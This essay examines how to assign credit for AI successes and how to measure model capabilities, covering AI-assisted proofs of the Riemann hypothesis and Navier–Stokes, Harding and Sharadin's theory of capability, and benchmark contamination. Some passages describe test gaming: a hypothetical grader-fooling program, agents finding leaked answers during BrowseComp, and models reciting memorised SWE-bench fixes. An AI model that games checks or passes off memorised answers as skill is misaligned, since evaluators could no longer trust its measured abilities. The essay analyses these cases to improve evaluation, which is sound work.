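Many AI systems search the web, run code, consult other models or take advice from people, so it can be unclear who deserves credit when they succeed. Epistemologists have a similar problem with knowledge that one person gets from another. Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar city asks the first passer-by for directions to the station and gets perfect ones. The visitor now knows the way, but the passer-by seems to deserve most of the credit for the visitor's belief being true. Jennifer Lackey used cases like this to argue against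 the view, held by Greco among others, that knowledge is a success for which the knower deserves credit.

Navarro finds the replies from Greco and Sosa convincing and describes two parts to them. The first is that finding a trustworthy source takes ability, even in friendly surroundings. The visitor would not ask a toddler or believe that the station was on the moon. Researchers call this kind of checking epistemic vigilance. The second is that knowledge can be distributed socially, so the visitor and the passer-by each supply part of what explains the true belief. But Pritchard agrees with Lackey that the informant deserves most of the credit.

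A visitor who can find the way around a city by asking for directions has a real ability, but a different one from finding the way unaided. Someone who sees a model answer a question with a search engine should likewise distinguish the ability to find answers by searching from the ability to answer without help.

A practical way to find out is to remove a part of the system, or swap it for another, and run the test again. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 arithmetic problems written in words. It has a calculator, and a tutor who may correct its work. The results, which are invented, look like this:

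| Who or what takes the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Model, calculator and tutor | 98 |
| Model and calculator | 90 |
| Model alone | 55 |
| Tutor and calculator, without the model | 97 |

The score of 98 is hardly any evidence about the model, because the tutor would have scored 97 without it. The 90 is evidence about the model with a calculator, and only the 55 is evidence about the model alone. The last row is the easiest to forget, because people testing a model rarely think to run the test without it.

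Subtracting scores does not always divide the credit sensibly. If the model and the calculator score 90 together and 0 separately, removing either one lowers the score by 90, so their contributions add up to twice the total. Redundant parts can get too little credit. If the system has two calculators, removing one does not change the score, even though the system may use a calculator on every question.

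Swapping components helps with both problems. If another brand of calculator makes no difference but a weaker model brings the score down to 40, the success depended on having a model this good and on having a calculator, but not on which brand. The examiner can also swap in a calculator that is sometimes wrong. A model that notices 47 + 38 can't be 850 and redoes the sum shows the vigilance that the replies to Lackey rely on, while a model that copies down 850 lacks it, like a visitor who would believe anything.

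### The Riemann hypothesis

Two mathematical results from 2026 show how hard it is to divide the credit in practice. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four checks of all or part of the proof, one of them with a second, independently written checking program. None found an error. The proof is correct, but checking it can't show which steps came from Alpöge and which from Claude.

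The best evidence on whose success it was is Alpöge's own announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says that he set himself and Claude the task of combining two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and that he guided them to the right setting for combining those ideas in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

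He singles out one step. The proof derives from a method Stepanov used on an analogous problem, which relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an expression vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length *X* the chain should have length √*X*, so a sum of length one million would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge expected this to astonish his fellow mathematicians.

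On this account, an expert chose the direction and the model supplied at least some of the decisive later steps. The account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes the model. He gives Claude credit he could have kept for himself, though his employer benefits from this.

An earlier attempt comes close to a swap. In August, Jared Sumner, an Anthropic employee, asked Claude to make a genuine attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's account, relayed by the software vendor MindStudio, Sumner is not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis but raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the request. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician examined the work afterwards.

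Alpöge may not account for the whole difference between August and November. His timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, which Claude could not have used in August. The two attempts may also have differed in effort. A fair comparison would give the same model the same materials and time, once with Alpöge and once with Sumner.

The evidence about what happens without Claude is better, because mathematicians had worked on the problem without it for well over a century. One of them, Alessandro Masullo, says his 940-page manuscript on a different approach is far from ready. The November proof is therefore strong evidence of what Claude can do with an expert like Alpöge. The August result, which is also impressive, is better evidence of what Claude can do with almost no mathematical guidance.

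Neither attempt reveals much about the scaffold, but a third project reveals more. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents spent eleven days in August writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a new scaffold based on a platform from a research group at Columbia University. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the project shows that Claude in this scaffold can turn known mathematics into a form that a computer can check, which is a different ability from discovering a proof.

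### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

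OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, all running on an unreleased model. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, along with some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, showing that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force.

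Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model and used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass the most useful insights between groups. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put it into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

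A model in a scaffold achieved this, with staff who decided where to direct the effort. OpenAI's announcement does not report a run with an older model in the same scaffold, or with only 100 agents on the full problem. Without such runs, outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from the new model and how much from the number of agents.

The basic method came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine explains that they combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that blows up. They had trouble because the combined layers could require an outside force too rough to satisfy the terms of the prize problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story. But using their published work doesn't count against OpenAI's system any more than it would against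 a human mathematician.

Unpublished work would be a different matter, and the dispute is about such work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, using both Claude and Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, dates their breakthrough to 15 August. They proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, and they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster says that they had put all their drafts into Codex, and that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions but got no answer.

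Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI concentrated on outside forces only after hearing about the pair's work, and that OpenAI has denied all the allegations. The company says that it started on 1 September because of a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. OpenAI said in its announcement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but did not rule this out. It also says that the two sides' proofs differ significantly, and that their Euler results differ too, since only the pair's involves an outside force. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that no evidence proves that the pair's private work trained OpenAI's model.

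If the drafts did reach the model, the proof would be just as correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the system could find a smooth force when no expert had already worked out how. Credit for that step would belong mostly to the pair. The drafts still couldn't explain the whole result, because the pair had not solved the Euler problem without an outside force or the full Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI's agents solved both. The step from Euler to Navier–Stokes is substantial, since even a little viscosity profoundly changes how a fluid behaves.

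OpenAI could investigate this by running the same scaffold with a model whose training data contained none of the pair's sessions. If that model also found a smooth force, the drafts would not be needed to explain the success.

The rumour may also have helped. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where word that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone else to find it with AI agents. OpenAI says it tried all the open Millennium problems and concentrated on Navier–Stokes after its agents had solved the Euler problem. But it also says it believed, from the rumour, that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes. Believing that a problem has just been solved is a good reason to spend a few million dollars on it, and a developer would not have that reason when working on a problem that nobody has solved.

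The pair's own Euler result was a success of models working with experts, but the experts did not fully understand the proof. Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster calling the first proof a model generated "the most horrendous I have ever read". The pair had a computer-checked version by 22 August and were still trying to understand the steps when the news became public. By Bradford's measure, their limited understanding would lower their competence in producing the proof. Yet they had chosen the approach and spent most of a year developing it, and it isn't clear that the models would have reached the result without them.

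*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objects that OpenAI's manuscript lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so readers can't tell who supplied the strategy, the intermediate steps or the final argument. "AI solved Navier–Stokes" is similarly flawed as a claim about capability, because it doesn't identify a system that anyone could test again. A testable claim would specify the model, the 10,000 agents with their tools, and the staff who directed the agents.

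## What it is for a model to have a capability

After settling which system a claim is about, an examiner still has to ask what it means for that system to be able to do something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin answer this question by adapting the literature on human abilities. They do not have to assume that a model is an agent, because things that are not agents can also be able to do something. A warmer atmosphere, for example, is able to hold more moisture.

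Harding and Sharadin define the model as only the trained function that takes in a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. They treat the wording of the prompt, the software that samples the tokens and any filter on the output as background conditions, like the lighting during an eye test. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and they would count a piece of scaffolding as part of the model if testers never varied it. The tester also has to define success. In a test of two-digit addition, each query is a pair of numbers such as (23, 34), however the prompt words it, and the model succeeds on that query if it outputs 57.

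### From one success to reliable success

Harding and Sharadin use the faults of the simplest rule, which they call naive, to work out what a better rule needs. Under the simplest rule, a model has an ability if it succeeds when run once on one query, and lacks the ability if it fails.

The naive rule first needs a reliability requirement. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and draws each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a language model has ever given. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, about one run in 50,000 will begin with the right answer to 23 + 34, and by the naive rule that run would prove that UNIFORM can add. UNIFORM can give the right answer in a weak sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates with someone who rolls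 a six with a fair die. But nobody tests a model for ability in that sense, so the rule should require success across a range of queries.

Some working definitions in machine learning are still close to the naive rule. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a model as capable of answering a question if a correct answer exists among the responses it can generate. In practice, it requires a success probability above a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. The guesser is right once in 179 guesses, or about 0.0056 of the time, so a threshold of 0.001 would make it capable of every addition on the test. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) defines a model's "capability ceiling" as the tasks it solves at least once in three runs, and measures reliability separately. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a higher bar to exclude lucky guesses.

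A good rule must also allow for failures that don't reflect on the ability. Someone who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries may make mistakes in dim light or when distracted, but still has the ability. Models are even more sensitive to circumstances. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) describes an experiment with an invented vocabulary in which the language model Sonnet scored 30%, then 0%, then 90% at proposing rules for difficult words. Between versions, the researchers changed only the prompt and the program that read the replies. The last version let the model reason before answering. A tester who stopped at the second version would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

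The way text is divided into tokens can interfere with a model's performance. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that miscount the letters in "strawberry", a word that may reach the model as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". Harding and Sharadin count this division as a background condition, so on their view a model that counts correctly when someone spells the word out letter by letter would have the ability to count letters.

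These two requirements lead to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox view, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least some background conditions. They think most practitioners hold this view. On this view, Sonnet's 90% would outweigh its 0%. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly defines capability as performance that stays well above a baseline across similar questions and prompts, but it averages over prompts, whereas the orthodox view goes by the best one.

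### Reliable success by coincidence

But Kevin could sort a whole collection correctly without being able to detect a forgery. He may have seen all the vases before, with their labels, and remembered which were forged. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model can give the right answer by repeating the number, without doing any addition.

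Such coincidences are a serious problem for the orthodox view because that view lets the tester choose any background conditions. Suppose a tester turns the query (23, 34) into the prompt "Output 57", the query (24, 34) into "Output 58", and so on. Almost any language model will then succeed on every query, so by the orthodox view almost any language model can add, even though the tester has done all the sums. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) would class the number in the prompt as assistance, which it defines as a change to the input that reduces the work needed to reach a target. It distinguishes assistance from what the system has stored. Harding and Sharadin want a rule that excludes such prompts without excluding good ones.

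One account of capability adapts an old idea about people, that they can do whatever they would do if they tried. On this account, a model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which an output reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at X.

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for producing an output that is best explained in this way, and they accept that this may not be trying in the full human sense. A model can try to add, in their sense, and get the sum wrong.

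The difference between the two views is easier to see if one splits a model's success rate in given conditions into two parts:

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try) + P(no try) × P(success | no try).

On the orthodox view, testers look for conditions that make the whole sum high, whereas Harding and Sharadin look for conditions that make P(success | try) high. When the tester writes "Output 57", all the successes fall into the last term of the sum, so Harding and Sharadin don't count them.

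This also helps explain what different techniques do to a model. Harding and Sharadin suggest that showing a model a few worked examples mainly makes it more likely to try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries. A model that can add may still score poorly on a test of addition because it rarely tries. If it attempts only one sum in five and gets 90% of its attempts right, it will score 18%, assuming it never succeeds by accident.

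### A test for trying

To find out what an output was directed at, Harding and Sharadin compare explanations by what they predict in altered circumstances. Their behavioural test has two parts, and an output counts as directed at X only if it passes both:

- The model gives a different output when the tester makes a change that matters to X.
- The model gives the same output when the tester makes a change that doesn't matter to X.

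When a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", a tester can check whether it is adding by varying the question. The answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to always output 57 will get 24 + 34 wrong. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to answer 57, but will probably give a different number when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+". The tester can also vary the instructions. If the model is repeating a number from them, changing that number from 57 to 61 should change the output to 61.

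The full evaluation goes as follows:

1. Decide what counts as success at X, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and sampling settings, and carry out steps 3 and 4 in each.
3. Run the model on every query.
4. Using a test chosen in advance, decide whether each output was directed at X, and discard those that were not.
5. Conclude that the model can do X if, in at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain.

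Researchers already alter benchmark items to catch memorised answers and misleading cues, and Harding and Sharadin think their account justifies this practice. They also conclude that when two models are compared, each should have the prompt that suits it best, because using the same prompt for both may handicap one of them. Comparisons with people raise the same issue. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that human participants sometimes get instructions and practice trials when the models get neither.

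### The five programs again

Suppose that 23 + 34 is one of the 100 questions on the addition test described earlier, so that the number 57 appears at the top of its prompt. Suppose also that 24 + 34 is not on the test, and that the memoriser looks questions up by their two numbers, so that rewording doesn't confuse it. The programs would then respond to changes like this:

| Program | 23 + 34, numbered 57 | 24 + 34, numbered 57 | "The sum of 23 and 34", numbered 57 | 23 + 34, numbered 12 |
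|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | 57 | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Memoriser | 57 | nothing | 57 | 57 |
| Cue-follower | 57 | 57 | 57 | 12 |
| Guesser, one guess at a time | 57, by luck | 131 | 88 | 164 |
| Grader-fooler | solved | solved | solved | solved |

The adder passes both parts of the test, while the cue-follower fails both because its answer depends on the question's label and not on the sum. But the tester has to change the sum and the label separately. If the tester changes the sum to 24 + 34 and also relabels the question 58, the cue-follower prints 58, the same answer as the adder.

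The grader-fooler fails the first part of the test because its output stays the same when the sum changes. The guesser fails the second because its individual guesses change even when nothing relevant has. But if the tester looks only at the guess that the examiner credits out of 2,000, the guesser will almost certainly appear to pass, with 57 for the original sum, 58 for the altered one and 57 for the reworded one. The examiner selects that guess knowing the answers, so the tester has to apply the test to the program's output before anyone selects from it.

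The memoriser is the difficult case for the behavioural test. For a sum on its sheet, its output changes when the sum changes, because an empty answer is different from 57, and stays the same when the wording or the label changes. Taken literally, the test therefore counts the memoriser as trying to add. For the 8,000 sums that aren't on its sheet, such as 24 + 34, it prints nothing, and it will almost always print nothing for a neighbouring sum like 25 + 34 too. Those outputs are insensitive to the sum, so the tester discards them as non-attempts. The remaining 100 are all correct, and the tester concludes that the memoriser can add.

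Harding and Sharadin plainly don't want this result, since they say that a model with a memorised answer will fail on an unseen question. Their definition can avoid it, though the test can't. If the model was adding, it should answer 58 to 24 + 34, whereas if it was looking up the answer, it should give no answer, which is what happened. So the tester should compare the new output with what each explanation predicts, not just check that it is new.

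A test of whether a model is attempting a task shouldn't require a correct answer after every change, because then every mistake would count as a failure to try. One example is the program that looks one digit ahead and assumes no carry when it can't tell. Its answers depend on both numbers throughout, and the best explanation of them is that it adds by a faulty rule. Its 360 errors on the 8,100 sums therefore count as failed attempts, which gives it a success rate of 95.6%. Whether that makes it able to add depends on how reliable the examiner needs it to be.

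### Explanations that behaviour can't settle

Any set of outputs has more than one possible explanation. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and also that no behavioural test can separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. Understanding a text and merely being sensitive to which words tend to occur together might be two such abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses this point to argue against inferring human-like cognition from good outputs. It proposes showing that systems we have no reason to consider cognitive can perform as well on the same benchmarks.

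Harding and Sharadin answer that testers may have to intervene on the model's internal representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on number helices shows that this is feasible for addition, but it is much less clear that it will work for broad abilities. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, observes that the mechanisms found so far mostly explain narrow behaviours. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that attempts to find belief-like states inside models are too fragile, and would ground interpretation in behaviour instead.

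Most claims about capability don't require testers to choose between explanations of a model's success that predict the same output for every possible input. Someone who wants to know whether a program can add has little reason to care about a difference that could never affect a sum. In practice, though, testers try only a few inputs, and explanations that predict the same outputs for those may predict different outputs for others.

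Another difficulty is that for some abilities every change may be relevant. Harding and Sharadin give the example of translation, where any change to the text could alter the correct translation. They may concede too much here, because they define an irrelevant change as one that leaves the query unchanged, and a tester can reword the instruction to translate a sentence without changing the sentence. The difficulty is more serious when a tester can vary only the wording. For instance, they admit that it is unclear how much one must reword a question before a model can no longer be recalling it.

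Insisting on exactly the same output after every irrelevant change would also be too strict for real models, whose answers often shift with the phrasing. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, treat such shifts as a separate term. In the simplest of the models they discuss,

observed score = capability + effect of the phrasing + random error.

One assumption is that the effects of phrasing average out to zero across all the natural ways of asking the question. Suppose a model gets a certain sum right 70% of the time on average across phrasings, but 85% of the time in the one phrasing that the benchmark uses. Repeating that item would give a more precise estimate of the 85%, but the correct figure is the 70% average, and estimating it requires testing more phrasings.

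### Outputs that the tester throws away

Harding and Sharadin's rule lets a tester discard every output that wasn't an attempt, so a model could look capable by attempting only problems that are easy for it. Suppose it tries 20 sums out of 1,000, gets them all right, and replies to the rest with a stock phrase. That phrase may be a refusal, or it may be what the model produces when it can't do a sum.

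They reply that the evidence gets weaker as the tester discards more, and that claims based on a narrow range of attempts deserve caution. They also recommend reporting how often a model tries, if the question is what it will do in practice. This advice about evidence is sensible, but the definition needs attention too. The grader-fooler never tries to add, so it is trivially true that it succeeds whenever it tries.

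They come closest to this problem when they imagine safety training that works perfectly, so that no prompt would ever make a model try to produce hate speech. We would probably say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know this sort of case from Keith Lehrer's example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. This person would take a red sweet if they chose to, but they are unable to make that choice.

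Harding and Sharadin can repair their account by borrowing a condition from other philosophers, who say that a person is able to do X if some action is practically available to them and they would do X if they tried it. According to the encyclopedia, those philosophers never explain what makes an action available. Harding and Sharadin do explain this for language models: an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. The grader-fooler has no chance of producing a number, so no way of adding is available to it. This handles the trivial case, but it makes ability depend partly on what a model is inclined to do, and the distinction between competence and performance was supposed to prevent that.

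### Memorising everything, and abilities that hold in one place

Harding and Sharadin think that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence and every forgery, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries, by an unusual method. Memory and detection count as different abilities only if they would give different answers for some possible vase. By the same reasoning, a memoriser with all 8,100 two-digit sums on its sheet can add two-digit numbers. It would still print nothing for 100 + 100, so it could not add in general. As with Greco's definition of ability, whether the memoriser can add depends on the range of cases in the claim.

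The range can also be a particular workplace. Kevin, with his limited memory, could do a good job for an auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has seen before. He would have a deployment-specific ability without the general one. It is more familiar for someone to have a general ability that they can't use in a particular situation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but can't do so there and then. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write something harmful, but the model and filter together can't deliver it. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which a person has the general ability to break but can't break while it is wrapped.

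Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues make the same point in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (2026) with the example of a wine glass in a protective box. The box doesn't make the glass itself any less fragile. One can measure the fragility of either the glass or the glass in its box, as long as one says which.

To test a deployment-specific ability, Harding and Sharadin would make only changes that the model could meet in its deployment. This seems right for Kevin, but it is lenient on the cue-follower. In an office where someone always labels each sum with its correct answer, the cue-follower passes. It does have a specific ability to supply correct sums in that office, but the ability is worthless because whoever writes the labels has already worked out the answers. So an examiner should also ask who or what keeps such a cue reliable in the deployment, and whether that will continue.

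### Rival accounts

Voudouris and colleagues regard a capability as a disposition, like fragility, and define it without reference to trying. They measure it by how the probability of success changes as a task becomes more demanding. For arithmetic, the tester would first decide what should affect success, such as the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying, and then vary these. The result is a curve or a surface instead of a single score. They treat inclinations, such as a tendency to refuse, as a different kind of disposition, which varies with incentives and must be measured separately.

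They compare an ordinary benchmark score to taking the temperature of tea with a random collection of indicators. Someone dips chocolate, a hand and several unlabelled tubes of liquid into the tea, counts how many react, and reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%. The number tends to be higher when the tea is hotter, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be in the kitchen.

The program that looks one digit ahead averages 95.6%. Under their approach, the tester would also separate the sums by type of carry and find that the program fails on all 360 where the tens digits add up to nine and the units carry, and succeeds on all the others. Someone deciding whether to use the program would much rather know this than the average.

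But this approach reveals a coincidence only if the tester thinks to check for it. On a test with labelled questions, the cue-follower's curve stays flat at 100% however long the numbers are and however much carrying they need, which would suggest an extraordinarily strong ability to add. The tester has to vary the label as well, which amounts to a perturbation test. Appealing to dispositions also doesn't avoid the older philosophical puzzles. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that analysing human abilities as dispositions to succeed when trying runs into some of the same problems as the simple conditional about trying.

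A different approach suits tasks with several stages. Jo and Wilson use the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which takes both addition and subtraction. A model that gets it wrong may lack either skill, or have both and make a mistake. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task by the success rates with no help, with correct results for the earlier stages, and with false ones. For this sum, the tester would first tell the model that 3 + 4 is 7 and see whether it can subtract 1, then tell it that 3 + 4 is 8. A model that then answers 7 can subtract but has used the false result, while one that answers 6 has checked the addition.

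All these methods work best when the tester knows which changes ought to matter, which is easy to know for addition but hard for something like reasoning. Freiesleben starts from this difficulty and takes the view, which goes back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, that a capability gets its meaning from a network of relations to specific tasks and to other abilities. In people, for example, reasoning goes along with working memory, and it shows in tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. On this view, researchers should describe the network before writing a benchmark, then check whether scores on the benchmark relate to other scores as the network predicts. A model that had memorised one reasoning test would probably stand out, because its other results would not match.

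Freiesleben would start with the network of relations among abilities that psychologists have established for people, partly because people who hear that a model can reason will expect it to have the other abilities that accompany reasoning in people. He grants, however, that reasoning may be related differently to a model's other abilities. A model whose scores don't fit the human network may have passed the reasoning test by a trick, or it may reason well without having those other abilities. Changing the test items would help distinguish these two cases, but someone would first have to decide which changes matter to reasoning.

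## Answers remembered from training

The memoriser gets full marks because it has stored the answer sheet. A language model can do the same by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published tests and their answers. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may still have the ability the test is meant to measure, so its marks are hard to interpret.

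### How the answers get in

Sometimes the training data simply include a copy of the test. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a tool for searching very large text collections, and reports that one collection contains 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Copies can also slip in late. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, examined Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. One of the last datasets it trained on contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers were reporting scores. (They have since fixed the error.)

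Spiesberger and colleagues mainly looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that look different from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. Olmo's training data included a function that does the same thing with different code. The researchers searched a 1% sample of the general text and all of the later, more specialised training data, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the problems in a benchmark from the programming contest site CodeForces.

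Answers also spread through discussion. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions as sources, along with practice datasets that imitate benchmark questions and developers who deliberately include test items in training data. Restricting access to a test only partly helps, because a model can pick up the contents by training on another model's outputs, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out. Even if nobody trains on a single item, developers who work for years to improve one score will tend to choose methods that suit that test, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) also counts as a form of contamination.

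An agent that can search the web may find the answer during the test itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research and inspected the pages it visited. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets, those pages contained the answer. The agent got 97.5% right when it opened a page with the answer, and 84.4% when its searches turned up only sites that host benchmarks or exam questions. The two groups contained different questions, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. Switching off the search engine lowered the MedMCQA score from 87.3% to 72.5%, but it also prevented legitimate research. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%.

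Anthropic made a cleaner comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The company identified 11 questions that a team of Claude agents had solved in an unintended way, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still got 8 right. They had the ability to answer those 8 through research, but their original passes were not achievements of research because the leak explains them.

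*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that shows how much direct training on a test can raise a score. A fairly small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. A version trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six tests averaged 53.3%. The gain is large, but the second model still failed nearly half the items after seeing every answer three times.

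### Looking for traces of memory

Anyone with the training data can search it for test items, but most developers keep their data private, and a search for matching text misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

A tester without access to the training data can question the model, either by giving it the first half of an item to see whether it supplies the rest word for word, or by asking for the reference solution. But it is hard to tell memory from good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 finding on SWE-bench, the larger programming benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes. Models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files from outside it, so much of the 76% may reflect guessing or a general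 familiarity with public code. Questioning also misses answers that a model can use but not recite.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that led the company to give up a benchmark it had created. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 that seemed fair. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

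It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task did not require. One problem fails any repair that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
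- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%.

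Memorized answers are easier to detect when tests require details missing from the problem description, because skill alone will rarely produce an unmentioned name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django added it in 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model had information from the release notes.

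OpenAI then systematically tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized material. For each problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the model to reveal details it could know only from training. GPT-5 had the problem's identifier, description, tests and "gold patch", the original human-written repair. It could change its questions and instructions from turn to turn, and could also write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and staff reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

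All three models reproduced repairs or descriptions for some problems. GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair for one problem after receiving part of a sentence from its description, about a login function that shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Opus 4.5 named the file and method involved in a problem from the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given only a problem's identifier, produced details of the description, the old and new versions of a rule for valid usernames, and the line numbers of the change.

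These examples differ in strength. A programmer who knows Django could guess most of GPT-5.2's repair from the hint, although the repair also checks for a missing password, which isn't in the hint. The repair deletes the lines Opus quoted, so a model taking the test would see them once it opened the file, and memory would mainly save it the search. Gemini's answer is the hardest to explain without memory, since nobody can deduce line numbers.

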